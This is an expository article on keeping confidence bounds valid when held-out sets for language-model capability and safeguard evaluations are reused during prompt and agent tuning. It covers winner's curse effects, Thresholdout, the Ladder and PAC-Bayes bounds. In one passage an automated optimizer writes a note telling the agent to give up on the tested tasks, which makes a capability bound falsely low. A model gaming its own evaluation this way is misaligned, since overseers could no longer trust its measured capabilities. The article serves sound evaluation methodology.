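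$$\Pr_M(X\le x)=\sum_{k=0}^{x}\frac{\binom{M}{k}\binom{R-M}{n-k}}{\binom{R}{n}}.$$

The upper bound is the largest $M$ for which this probability is at least $\delta$. The coverage proof is the same as for Clopper-Pearson, with the count $M$ in place of the rate $p$.

The probability of no successes in the 100 draws is 6.1% if $M=4$ and 3.0% if $M=5$. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the configuration would solve at most 4 of the 200 tasks, or 2%. This is lower than the binomial 2.95% because the evaluator has already seen the configuration fail half of the 200 tasks, so any it would solve are among the other 100. The difference shrinks as the pool grows, and with 100 tasks tested out of 1,000, the bound is 28 tasks, or 2.8%. If the model's results vary from run to run, $M$ is the number of tasks it would solve with one run on each.

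If the evaluator ran all 200 tasks and the model failed every one, the count of zero successes would be exact for those runs. The 95% upper bound on the model's success rate in a wider population of tasks would still be 1.5%, and that bound would be valid only if the 200 tasks were drawn independently from that population.

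## What happens when prompts or elicitation were tuned on the held-out set?

Suppose the developer with 60 tuning tasks and 100 held-out tasks runs the frozen configuration on the 100, dislikes the result, rewrites the prompt and runs the 100 again. The formula for the bound is unchanged, but one step of its proof no longer holds. That step, the conditioning argument, requires the held-out tasks to be independent of everything used to choose the configuration. The developer rewrote the prompt in response to the held-out results, so the configuration is now $c(T,H)$, a function of both the tuning set $T$ and the held-out results $H$.

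Knowing the configuration therefore tells us something about the tasks. If the developer kept prompt B because it beat prompt A on these 100 tasks, they are more likely than a fresh sample to be tasks that suit B. In general, the distribution of the score given that the search chose $c$,

$$\Pr(X_c\le x\mid c(T,H)=c),$$

is no longer the binomial with rate $p_c$, and the Clopper-Pearson proof needs it to be. Exchangeability fails too. Swapping a tested task with a new one could have changed which prompt the developer kept, so the two kinds of task no longer play the same role, and the weaker guarantee for one future trial lapses as well.

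The problem is much older than language models. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) observe that statistical theory assumes analysts choose their analysis before gathering the data, while in practice they choose it after looking at the data. They also point out that looking even once can be enough to invalidate the conclusions.

### How a held-out set gets used up

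Evaluators compromise a held-out set when they let its results influence what they go on to test or report. Running the tasks alone doesn't do this. The most obvious way to compromise the set is to compare several prompts by held-out score and keep the best, but other decisions based on the results can also compromise it.

One way is to read the transcripts of failed runs and repair the agent. Suppose six of the 100 tasks fail because the agent cannot open an unusual file format. Adding a parser is good elicitation, and it raises the true rate. But the developer noticed the format because it happened to be common in this sample. If such tasks make up 1% of the population and the parser makes all of them solvable, the held-out score rises by 6 points and the capability rate by only 1. (METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has a rule on fixing failures at test time.)

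Changes to the scoring can move the bound in either direction. If the model solves 3 of the 100 tasks, the 95% upper bound is 7.6%. An evaluator who reviews the three successes and decides that two relied on an unintended hint will report 1 of 100 and a bound of 4.7%. One who drops all three tasks as flawed will report 0 of 97 and a bound of 3.0%. Either decision may be right, but nobody examined the 97 failures as closely, and some of those tasks may have flaws that made them unsolvable. Discarding a task for a fault found before any model ran on it only makes the sample smaller.

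Rerunning failures changes what counts as a trial. If a model has a 5% chance of success on every task and the evaluator gives each failure a second attempt, the chance of a recorded success rises to 9.75%. A lower bound computed from that count is not a reliable bound on the single-attempt success rate. If the evaluator instead reruns the successes to check that they weren't flukes, the chance falls to 0.25%.

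Tuning on the held-out set is easiest to overlook when it was done with an earlier model. Suppose a developer tests model A on the 100 tasks, studies its failures, improves the agent, and some months later tests model B on the same tasks with the improved agent. These are tuning tasks for B, even though nobody tuned anything on B's results, because the agent is part of B's configuration and its design depends on them.

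### Keeping the highest score

How much tuning on the held-out set damages a bound depends on the direction of the selection and on which bound the evaluator wants. In the clearest case, a developer writes 20 configurations before seeing any held-out result, runs each on 100 tasks, and reports the one with the highest score.

Suppose that all 20 have a true rate of 5% and that the results are independent. A configuration's 95% lower bound is false if it has at least 10 successes, since 10 of 100 gives a lower bound of 5.5%. That has a probability of 2.82% for any one configuration. The probability that it happens to at least one of the 20 is

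$$1-(1-0.0282)^{20}\approx 44\%.$$

The winning configuration averages 9.4 successes, so a developer who reports its score without correction will report nearly twice the true rate. If all 20 configurations run on the same tasks, their results will tend to rise and fall together, and the error probability is usually smaller. It falls back to 2.8% if they always succeed on the same tasks, and by the union bound it can never exceed 56%.

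The winner's upper bound, by contrast, remains valid, and it covers even the best rate on the menu. To prove it, let $b$ be the configuration with the highest true rate. Nobody knows which one that is, but it was the best before the test began and does not depend on the held-out results. Its score $X_b$ is therefore binomial, and $p_b\le U(X_b)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The winner scored at least as high as $b$, and the exact bound $U$ never falls as the number of successes rises, so the winner's bound is at least $U(X_b)$. Hence

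$$\Pr\Bigl(\max_k p_k\le U\bigl(\max_k X_k\bigr)\Bigr)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The proof requires every configuration to run on the same number of tasks, but it makes no assumption about how their results are related, and the bound needs no correction for the number of configurations. If all 20 configurations fail all 100 tasks, the developer can say with 95% confidence that none of them has a success rate above 2.95%. The equal-shares bound for 20 configurations is higher, at 5.8%, because it covers any rule for choosing among them, including choosing the one with the lowest score.

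A developer making a safety claim with a short, fixed menu of configurations therefore doesn't need to split the tasks. If the developer uses all 160 tasks for the final test and no configuration succeeds on any of them, the upper bound is 1.9%. The drawback is that lucky successes by one configuration now raise the developer's bound. In the example with true rates of 5%, a single configuration with five successes would have an upper bound of about 10%, while the highest-scoring configuration on the menu, with nine successes, would have one of about 15%.

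#### Prompts invented during the search

The proof fails when the search writes new prompts in response to held-out results. If the menu includes every prompt the search might have written, the best one is fixed, but the developer probably never ran it, so the winner may have scored lower than that prompt would have. If the menu includes only the prompts the developer ran, the best one depends on the held-out results, so its score is no longer binomial.

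An artificial example shows how the upper bound can then be false. After a first run with 100 failures, an automated optimizer adds a tool that lets the model solve 10% of new tasks. To save tokens, it also writes a note that lists the 100 tested tasks as unsolvable and tells the agent to give up on them. The second run again ends in 100 failures, and the bound of 2.95% is less than a third of the true rate. Most searches will instead make the measured rate too high, because they favour changes that help on the tested tasks. That makes a false upper bound less likely in practice, but it doesn't prove that the bound holds. If the starting prompt was fixed in advance and took part in the comparison, the winner's upper bound still covers the starting prompt's rate, though not necessarily the winner's own.

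Building a new configuration from the held-out scores can inflate the lower bound far more than picking the best one from a fixed list. Suppose a model's answers to 100 yes/no questions are unrelated to the truth under each of 400 prompts. The best prompt will score about 65% by luck. If the developer looks at the scores once, reverses the answers from every prompt that scored below half, and takes a majority vote of all 400, the combination gets about 94% of the same questions right. That gives a lower bound above 85%, although the combination gets only 50% of new questions right. More generally, Dwork and colleagues show that the number of averages a dataset can estimate accurately grows exponentially with its size if the averages are chosen in advance, but when the choice depends on earlier results, computing them directly on the dataset is accurate only for a number proportional to its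 size.

#### Comparing a winner with its successor

Selection can also protect a comparison between two systems from overstating an improvement. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) studies a developer who picks the highest-scoring of several models on a panel of questions, trains an update of that model, and asks whether the update is better. To save money, the developer reuses the old model's panel scores. A score selected as the best tends to be too high because of luck (the "winner's curse"), so reusing it makes the update look worse by comparison.

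Chen and Li use an exact test that counts only the questions on which the two models differ. If the update is no better, a differing question is no more likely to favour the update than the old model. Selection shifts the odds further towards the old model, because questions that only it got right helped it to be chosen and are therefore overrepresented among winners. Chen and Li prove that the chance of wrongly declaring an improvement is at most 5%, whichever model won and however strongly the candidates' results are correlated. The training recipes for the updates must be fixed before anyone sees the panel, and the paper gives an example in which choosing the update from the panel results invalidates the guarantee.

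In experiments with Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, two small open models, the winner's panel score exceeded its score on separate test questions by an average of 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the study. Luck raised scores less after the updates, so the reused panel understated the updates' gains by 1.1 to 1.75 points. This understatement helps an evaluator who wants to show that extra training added a dangerous capability, but hurts one who wants to show that it added none, because it can hide a real increase.

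### Keeping the lowest score

When developers tune safeguards, they search for low scores instead of high ones. They may try different refusal instructions, or different thresholds for a filter on dangerous requests, and keep the setting under which the fewest attacks succeed. This favours settings that scored low by chance, so the upper bound on the attack success rate is the one that no longer holds at its stated confidence level.

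Suppose that a developer tries 20 settings, that each truly lets 3% of attacks through, and that each faces 100 independent attacks. A given setting shows no successes 4.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

$$1-(1-0.97^{100})^{20}\approx 62\%.$$

The developer then reports a bound of 2.95%, which is slightly too low. Larger errors are also common. If 5% of attempts succeed under every setting, any setting with zero or one observed success gives a bound below the true rate. The search finds such a setting 53% of the time, and finds one with no successes 11% of the time. Dividing the allowed error probability by the number of settings corrects the bound when the list of settings is fixed.

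No such division helps if the developer reads the successful attacks and blocks them. If 5 of 100 attacks get through, a filter that recognises only those five is certain to bring the count to zero, but it leaves the rate on new attacks at 5%. The 2.95% upper bound would then reflect only how thoroughly the developer had blocked the old attacks, and would not limit the rate on new ones.

The same selection occurs outside safeguards when a company tests several checkpoints of a model for a dangerous capability and releases the one with the lowest score, or when an evaluator tries several agents and reports the weakest. The lower bound still holds under selection in this direction, by the mirror image of the earlier proof, but it doesn't support a safety claim.

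### How large the effect is with language models

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the reporting rule matters after real prompt searches. They ran eleven open-weight models on the math and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used two search methods (random search and DSPy, a tool that optimizes prompts automatically) and four budgets, which gave 176 combinations of model, subject, method and budget. Each search used a small pool of questions to produce a shortlist of prompts, and they set aside a separate pool for reporting. The naive rule is to score every shortlisted prompt on the whole reporting pool and report the highest score.

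SIREN, the study's repeated-split method, divides the reporting pool in half ten separate times. In each split, one half determines how much weight each prompt receives and the other half supplies the scores. The study's reference value was the average result of the same weighting rule over 100,000 random splits. The naive winner's score exceeded this reference by 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points on average, depending on the subject and the search method. SIREN's estimate stayed within 0.2 points of it.

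The difference changed some conclusions about whether tuning had helped. For Yi-1.5 on math questions, the reference accuracy was 19.6% with the default prompt and 19.3% after one of the DSPy searches, but the naive winner's score was 21.4%. The naive report matched the reference on whether the tuned system beat the default in 109 of the 176 combinations, and SIREN matched it in 167.

These figures overstate the role of luck, because the reference favours SIREN. The weighting rule gives a prompt only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 10 points lower, so the reference is close to the average over the shortlist. A developer who deploys the best prompt may really do better than that average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the methods have different targets. When they judged each method against its own target, the naive winner was off by only 0.22 points and got 165 of the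 176 verdicts right, the same number as SIREN. But this check understates the role of luck, because it treats the observed table of scores as the whole population of questions and so cannot count luck in the table itself as error.

A simulation in the same paper avoids both problems because the true rate is known. With 50 equally good configurations and 500 questions, ordinary 95% intervals around the top scorer's result contained the true rate 49.3% of the time. In every miss, the whole interval lay above the true rate, so only the lower bound failed, as the argument about a fixed menu predicts.

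SIREN would be a poor replacement for the exact bound in a safety claim. Its guarantee is only asymptotic and covers the weighted rule, not the single prompt that a developer would deploy. If every prompt fails every task, its interval shrinks to a point at zero, as an ordinary bootstrap interval does.

#### Small sets, reused many times

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) provides the most useful evidence for small test sets. Hu and Tang let Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a selection set. This set had 16, 64 or 256 questions and stayed the same in every round. They also scored the results on 600 questions that the loop never used.

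In a pre-registered study of four combinations of model and task, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the 16 questions used to select it than on 600 untouched questions. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In a secondary analysis that subtracted the starting instruction's own error on the selection set, the average inflation in later rounds was 13.6 points with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. When the task was sorting bank customers' queries, loops with 16 questions gained 12.5 points on those questions, while accuracy on the untouched set fell slightly.

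The validation scores that established prompt optimizers use to choose a prompt were inflated in the same way. GEPA, which rewrites instructions based on earlier failures, showed a validation gain of 38.8 points on a question-sorting task with 16 validation questions, but the real gain was 19.2. On the banking task, the validation gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. The gap was larger when GEPA started from an already strong program, with validation gains of 25 points on both tasks and real gains of 1.6 and 4.1.

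Some of the inflation is self-limiting, because an incumbent that scored well by luck is hard to beat on the same questions. Chen and Li make use of this effect. With 16 questions, gains over an incumbent that the loop had already selected were overstated by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 points predicted by a model with fresh questions in each round. Hu and Tang consider this result consistent with a lock-in effect of this kind but do not isolate the cause.

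Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection removed the bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The experiments used small models on short questions, with success rates mostly far from zero, so the figures won't transfer directly to agents in a cyber range. The set sizes are still relevant, because Gemini 3 Pro's two cyber sets had 12 and 13 challenges.

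### Why reuse looked harmless on ImageNet and Kaggle

Many machine-learning researchers came to believe that reusing a test set does little harm, and they had evidence for it from before the current language models. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had tuned their models on the old test images for about a decade. On the new images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

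The newest models tended to lose less accuracy than older ones. If tuning on the old images had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, since they came at the end of the longest search. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the models kept almost the same ranking. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. The drop disappeared when the new ImageNet test set was made up of the images that human labellers agreed on most. The paper does not rule out every effect of reuse, because tuning might have inflated all the scores by a similar amount without changing the ranking or the slope.

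*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) found little overfitting from test-set reuse in 120 competitions on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. Kaggle competitors see their scores on a public part of the test data throughout the contest, and a private part decides the final ranking. The paper compared the public and private scores. Even among the top tenth of submissions, overfitting typically accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy. This result contrasts with the view of Dwork and colleagues, who in 2015 had cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting.

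Neither result says much about small safety tests, and the main reason is size. ImageNet's reused set has 50,000 images, and the public test sets of the four most popular accuracy competitions on Kaggle ranged from about 3,000 to over 500,000 examples. When $K$ equally good systems have independent results, the winner's score exceeds the true rate by about

$$m_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $m_K$ is the average of the largest of $K$ standard normal draws, about 3.2 for $K=1{,}000$. For 1,000 classifiers with a true accuracy of 80%, that is 0.6 points on 50,000 images and 13 points on 100 tasks. So the small effects on ImageNet and Kaggle are about what theory predicts for sets of that size, and the large ones that Hu and Tang found on 16 questions are no contradiction.

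Kaggle's exceptions point the same way. Roelofs and colleagues set aside two competitions with large gaps between public and private scores because their test sets were, in effect, tiny. One had 90 public examples. The other had about 4,000 in total, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. An evaluator with 100 variations on seven simulated networks is in much the same position. (Small sets also make scores noisier, so these gaps need not all be overfitting.)

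Kaggle competitors also learned far less from each submission than a safety tester learns from a run, because they received only a score and never saw the labels. A tester who reads the transcripts of 100 agent runs knows which tasks failed and at which step, and can write a fix for each failure.

One of the explanations that Recht and colleagues offer for the lack of harm does apply to prompts. The image classifiers were similar and made many of the same mistakes, so one was less likely to score much higher than the others by luck. Prompts for one language model are often similar too, which probably makes the optimism from choosing among them smaller than the formula suggests. But an error of one percentage point, which is negligible for a classifier with 80% accuracy, is as large as the threshold itself when a developer wants to show that a model succeeds on fewer than 1% of tasks.

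## Can a held-out set that has been used still give a valid bound?

A used held-out set can still give a valid bound if the evaluator knows how its results influenced the choice of configuration and accepts a wider bound. After a clean run on 100 tasks, the 95% upper bound may still be 2.95% or may be close to 100%, depending on what the developer had already learned from those tasks.

### A list fixed in advance

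The simplest repair applies when the developer writes down $K$ configurations before running any of them on the held-out set. This is Langford's method with equal shares: the evaluator computes each exact bound with an error chance of $\delta/K$, and the developer may pick any configuration for any reason. If the chosen one has no successes, its upper bound is

$$U=1-\left(\frac{\delta}{K}\right)^{1/n}\le\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\ln K}{n}.$$

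For 0 of 100, this gives 5.8% with 20 configurations and 9.4% with 1,000. Doubling the list adds at most 0.7 percentage points.

The correction also makes the lower bound valid again. In the earlier example of 20 configurations with a true rate of 5%, the top scorer's lower bound was false 44% of the time. Dividing the error chance by 20 raises the number of successes needed for a false bound from 10 to 13, and the chance that any of the 20 configurations gets that many is 2.9%.

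A developer who keeps the highest scorer doesn't need to correct the upper bound, as the proof for a fixed menu showed. Developers need the correction if they keep the lowest scorer, as when tuning safeguards, or if they choose on other grounds such as cost.

### Testing safeguards in a fixed order

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns the choice of a setting into a series of hypothesis tests. The developer sets a limit $p_0$ on the attack success rate. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that its true rate exceeds $p_0$, and the p-value is the probability of seeing this few successful attacks or fewer if the rate were exactly $p_0$. Rejecting the hypothesis certifies the setting. If the procedure keeps the chance of even one false certification below $\delta$, the developer may choose any certified setting, even by looking at the same data again, such as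 the filter that blocks the fewest harmless requests.

Suppose a developer tests 20 filter strengths on 100 independent attacks, and the limit on the attack success rate is 5%. If the true rate is 5%, the probability that no attack succeeds is 0.59%, and the probability that at most one succeeds is 3.7%. Dividing a 5% error chance by 20 would require a p-value of at most 0.25%, so the developer could not certify any filter strength, even one that stopped every attack.

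Fixed-sequence testing avoids this. The developer orders the filters before the test, say from strictest to loosest, tests each one at the full 5%, and stops at the first that fails. The developer certifies every filter before that one, and a filter now passes if at most one attack succeeds.

No correction is necessary. The procedure can certify any filter whose true rate is above the limit only if the first such filter in the order passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

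Any order is valid if the developer chooses it without the held-out data, but a bad order can waste the test, because the developer certifies nothing if the first filter fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest learning the order from separate data, such as a tuning set. They also allow several starting points if the allowed chance of error is divided among them. In this example, the developer could use eight starting points and still certify a filter that stopped every attack.

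The choice of p-value matters at low rates. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) describes the procedure with a p-value from Hoeffding's inequality, $e^{-2n(p_0-\hat p)^2}$. If none of 100 attacks succeeds and the limit is 5%, this p-value is 0.61, which is too large to certify that the success rate is below the limit. The exact binomial p-value for the same result is 0.006.

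### Counting what the search could have seen

An adaptive search writes new prompts in response to held-out scores, so the developer can't list them beforehand. But the list of prompts the search could have ended up with is still finite, and the evaluator only needs to know its length.

Consider an automated search that learns nothing about the held-out tasks except each configuration's score out of 100. Fix the tuning set and the search's random choices. The first configuration is then fixed too. The second depends only on the first score, which has 101 possible values, so there are at most 101 possible second configurations. After ten scores there are at most $101^{10}$ possible final ones. Dividing the error chance by that number gives a bound, for 0 of 100, of

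$$1-\left(\frac{0.05}{101^{10}}\right)^{1/100}\approx 39\%.$$

Dwork and colleagues prove the general rule that if each possible output of a search would be misleading with probability at most $\beta$ on a random dataset, then the search returns a misleading output with probability at most $\beta$ times the number of possible outputs.

The count of possible messages must include everything that reaches the developer. The running time, the token bill and the error log all carry information about the tasks. If the developer reads transcripts of the held-out runs, the number of possible messages is too large to give a useful bound.

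#### Pass or fail

Most of the 39% comes from the precision of the scores. In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) propose that the data holder release only one bit per test, whether the hypothesis passed, and withhold even the p-value. They prove that if a researcher tests up to $s$ hypotheses and stops after $k$ have passed, the chance of accepting a false one is at most $s^k$ times the error chance of a single test.

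When the researcher stops at the first pass, this correction is the same as for a list of $s$ hypotheses fixed in advance. Nakkiran and Błasiok explain why with a thought experiment in which the researcher assumes that every answer will be "fail" and lists in advance the hypotheses they would try. The hypotheses actually tested are the start of that list, up to and including the first one that passes.

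The table shows what this saves a developer tuning a safeguard. A configuration passes if all 100 attacks fail, and the final configuration passes.

| Results seen before the final run | Exact scores | Pass or fail | Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 23% | 6.3% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 39% | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 61% | 15.5% | 5.9% |

The last column requires the evaluator to set a limit on the number of attempts beforehand. Without a limit, the evaluator can give attempt $j$ the share $6/(\pi^2j^2)$ of the error chance, since these shares add up to 1. A first pass on the eleventh attempt then gives a bound of 8.0% instead of 5.3%.

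#### When every run is clean

During elicitation, the developer improves the agent because the model keeps failing, and those failures can support the claim of safety. Suppose that eleven successive agents all score 0 of 100, and that the developer learns only those zeros from the held-out set. Only one sequence of scores produces this result, so the eleven agents built along it form a fixed list. If any of them has a true success rate above 2.95%, the first such agent must still score zero for this result to occur, which has a probability below 5%. The ordinary bound of 2.95% therefore covers all eleven agents, with no correction for reusing the held-out set.

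This works only if the developer planned to make the claim only if every run is clean. A developer who also wants to make a fallback claim if a run succeeds has to reserve part of the allowed error probability for it. Reserving 1 of the 5 percentage points raises the clean-run bound to 3.2%. The developer can still read transcripts and repair the agent, but only using the tuning tasks.

### The Ladder

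Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, apply the counting argument to public leaderboards, where contestants want to see scores and not just verdicts. Their mechanism reports a new score only when it is a clear improvement. For a safeguard, with the attack success rate as the quantity to reduce, it works as follows:

1. Fix a step size $\eta$, such as 10 percentage points.
2. Run the new configuration on the held-out set.
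3. If its attack success rate is lower than the best reported rate by more than $\eta$, report the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise repeat the old one.

The Ladder's reported rate never rises, and it can fall only about $1/\eta$ times. With steps of 10 points, ten reports form a non-increasing sequence drawn from eleven possible values. There are $\binom{20}{10}=184{,}756$ such sequences, which gives a bound of 14% for a final configuration with 0 of 100. Rounding the scores without the improvement rule would give 24%. The advantage grows with the length of the search. After 100 reports, the Ladder still gives 29%, while exact scores would give 99%.

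Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error in tracking the best submission is of order $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ after $k$ submissions. If the leaderboard reports exact scores instead, a contestant can force an error of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ by combining random answers, much like the earlier majority vote of 400 prompts. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest, and the Ladder changed the top ten only slightly. The replay used a version that sets its own step size with a significance test. They describe this approach as primarily heuristic, so the proof does not cover it.

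They suggest that the Ladder may also explain why reuse is sometimes harmless. Analysts who consult the held-out set only to check whether a new version clearly beats the old one are in effect running the Ladder by hand. The protection weakens if several people pool what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. The same would apply to a company whose elicitation teams each had their own Ladder and shared results.

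The step size is a serious drawback for dangerous capabilities. A developer using steps of 10 points cannot see an attack success rate fall from 8% to 2%, and using finer steps removes most of the saving.

### Thresholdout

Dwork and colleagues protect the held-out set with random noise. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the developer and the held-out tasks, and the developer may do anything with the tuning tasks. Before the search begins, the evaluator chooses a threshold $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. For each configuration the developer submits, the algorithm does the following:

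1. It compares the configuration's score on the tuning set with its score on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than $T$, with some noise added to the threshold, it returns the tuning score, which the developer already knew.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score plus noise and reduces the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

A search that does not overfit therefore learns little more than that its tuning scores can be trusted.

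#### Why noise limits what leaks

Replacing one task changes the average score on $n$ held-out tasks by at most $1/n$. If the noise is much larger than that, the replacement hardly changes the probabilities of the algorithm's answers. With Laplace noise, no probability changes by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon=2B/(\sigma n)$. This property is called differential privacy and comes from research on protecting personal data. It also holds for anything the developer computes from the answers, including the final configuration.

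A configuration chosen in this way cannot be closely fitted to the held-out tasks. If one of those tasks were replaced with a fresh draw, the search would choose each configuration with nearly the same probability, so the chance that the chosen configuration solves the original task is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the chance that it solves a fresh one. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, its average held-out score is at most 10.5% higher, in relative terms, than its average true rate.

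As Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, point out, limiting the average bias is not enough for a confidence interval. That requires a longer proof, in which the error is small with high probability. For $m$ queries, each accurate to within $\tau$, Dwork and colleagues show that it suffices to have

$$n\ge C\,\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{\tau^2}\,\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\ln\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{\tau}}\right\}$$

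for some constant $C$. The total number of queries enters only through its logarithm, so it can grow exponentially with $n$. The number that overfit can grow almost as fast as $n^2$. Giving every query its own fresh part of the data supports far fewer. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) puts the error of that method at order $\sqrt{k\ln k/n}$ for $k$ queries, so their number can grow only a little more slowly than $n$ itself.

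#### The experiment with no signal

Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on data in which the attributes had no relation to the label. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign. The analyst then built a classifier from the kept attributes with the largest training correlations.

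No classifier can be right more than 50% of the time on such data, but with 500 attributes, both the training set and the reused held-out set showed an accuracy of over 63%. When the analyst could query the held-out set only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%. It was off by up to 4 points because the threshold was set at 0.04. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

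#### A few hundred tasks are too few

The experiment used less noise than the proof requires, and Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's parameters are not meant for direct use. For ten queries accurate to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, with a budget of one, their theorem requires about a million held-out tasks. By Hoeffding's inequality, ten fresh sets with the same guarantee would need 300 tasks each, or 3,000 in all.

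Some of this comes from loose proofs, which later work has tightened. Jung and colleagues proved bounds that beat data splitting at much smaller sample sizes than earlier bounds could. But Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, found that even their own optimized bounds needed extremely large samples to beat it. With 100 tasks and ten queries, their formula for answers with Gaussian noise gives a margin of more than 100 percentage points at every noise level.

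The noise is a problem whichever proof is used. To get $\varepsilon=0.1$ from 100 tasks with a budget of one, Thresholdout must add noise with an average magnitude of 20 percentage points to the score it releases. A score that noisy is useless for telling whether a rate is above 1%.

Rogers and colleagues offer a more practical alternative called Guess and Check. The analyst guesses both a value and a margin of error, by any method, and the algorithm checks the guess against the held-out set. The algorithm widens later intervals according to the number of possible sequences of answers, which stays small while the guesses pass. In their experiments, it beat data splitting at modest sample sizes. A developer who needs only one upper bound at the end gains little by using Guess and Check instead of pass-or-fail testing, because Guess and Check is designed to give accurate answers throughout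 the process.

### A price for every prompt

The repairs for adaptive search described so far all restrict what the developer sees. With PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bounds, the developer can read every held-out transcript, but how loose the bound is depends on the final prompt. These bounds extend Langford's idea of giving each possible configuration a share of the error chance. For prompts, the shares can come from a language model, which assigns a probability $P(c)$ to every possible text $c$. These probabilities add up to at most 1. Short, natural prompts get much larger shares than long or strange ones.

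Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, use the bound

$$p_c\le\hat p_c+\sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(c)+\ln(n/\delta)+2}{2n-1}},$$

where $\hat p_c$ is the error rate on the examples used for tuning and $p_c$ is the true rate. The term $-\ln P(c)$ is the sum, over the prompt's tokens, of how surprising the language model finds each one. The evaluator must fix the language model and anything it is conditioned on before seeing the data.

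Akinwande and colleagues applied it to CLIP, a model that classifies an image by finding the text description that fits it best. A greedy search tried every word fragment in CLIP's vocabulary at each position in the prompt and kept the one that reduced the training error most. On CIFAR-10, the bound on the error rate of the resulting prompts was 6.3%, and the error on test images was 2.8%. For hand-written ImageNet prompts, the bound was 31.9% and the test error 25.6%. These bounds are tight for deep learning, where such bounds often exceed 100%. They are guaranteed only if CLIP was not trained on the images used to tune the prompts, which the researchers could not check.

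With little data the bounds are much looser. When the search had only 20 images per class, the CIFAR-10 bound rose to 63%, although the test error was 14%. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, improved on this by telling the language model what the task was before asking how probable a prompt was. They tuned prompts for Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech, using 150 to 300 examples. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had the best bound, 46.8% at 90% confidence, and a test error of 11.2%. Without the task description, the best bound was 88.2%. Madras and colleagues say that 46.8% is probably still too high to be useful. Their choice of formula accounts for part of the looseness, since the relative-entropy bound with the same share would give about 35%.

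Their figures also show what a prompt would cost in a capability test. Given the task description, the language model assigned "Is this hate speech?" a log-probability of −17.4. With that share, the exact bound for 0 of 100 is

$$1-\left(0.05\,e^{-17.4}\right)^{1/100}\approx 18.5\%.$$

A 30-word prompt tuned only for accuracy had a log-probability of −83.3, which gives a bound of 58%. An agent's instructions and code run to thousands of words, so their log-probability would be much lower and the bound would be practically 100%.

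A developer who changes an existing agent only slightly can get a tighter bound by correcting for the number of possible changes. If the developer froze the old agent and listed 1,000 possible edits before the held-out run, then picks one of them, the bound is 9.4%, even if the developer reads every transcript before choosing. The correction also shrinks as the test grows. With 1,000 tasks, correcting for the four-word prompt would raise a clean-run bound only from 0.3% to 2.0%.

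### Fresh tasks

In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork and colleagues describe the textbook remedy for reuse, which is to collect a fresh sample whenever an analysis depends on the old one. They sought an alternative because an analyst who asks $m$ questions in turn would need $m$ samples. A developer making a safety claim needs only one fresh set, for the final configuration. The scores along the way don't have to be accurate, so the developer can use the whole old set for tuning.

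The fresh set can be surprisingly small. If a repair divides the error chance by $K$, a clean run on $n$ used tasks gives the same bound as a clean run on

$$n\cdot\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln(1/\delta)+\ln K}$$

fresh ones. The table applies this to 100 used tasks.

| How the developer used the 100 tasks | Repaired bound, 0 of 100 | Fresh tasks that do as well |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the first pass, on the eleventh attempt | 5.3% | 56 |
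| Chose freely from 20 listed configurations | 5.8% | 50 |
| Saw ten Ladder reports in steps of 10 points | 14% | 20 |
| Read everything, then wrote a four-word prompt | 18.5% | 15 |
| Saw ten exact scores | 39% | 7 |

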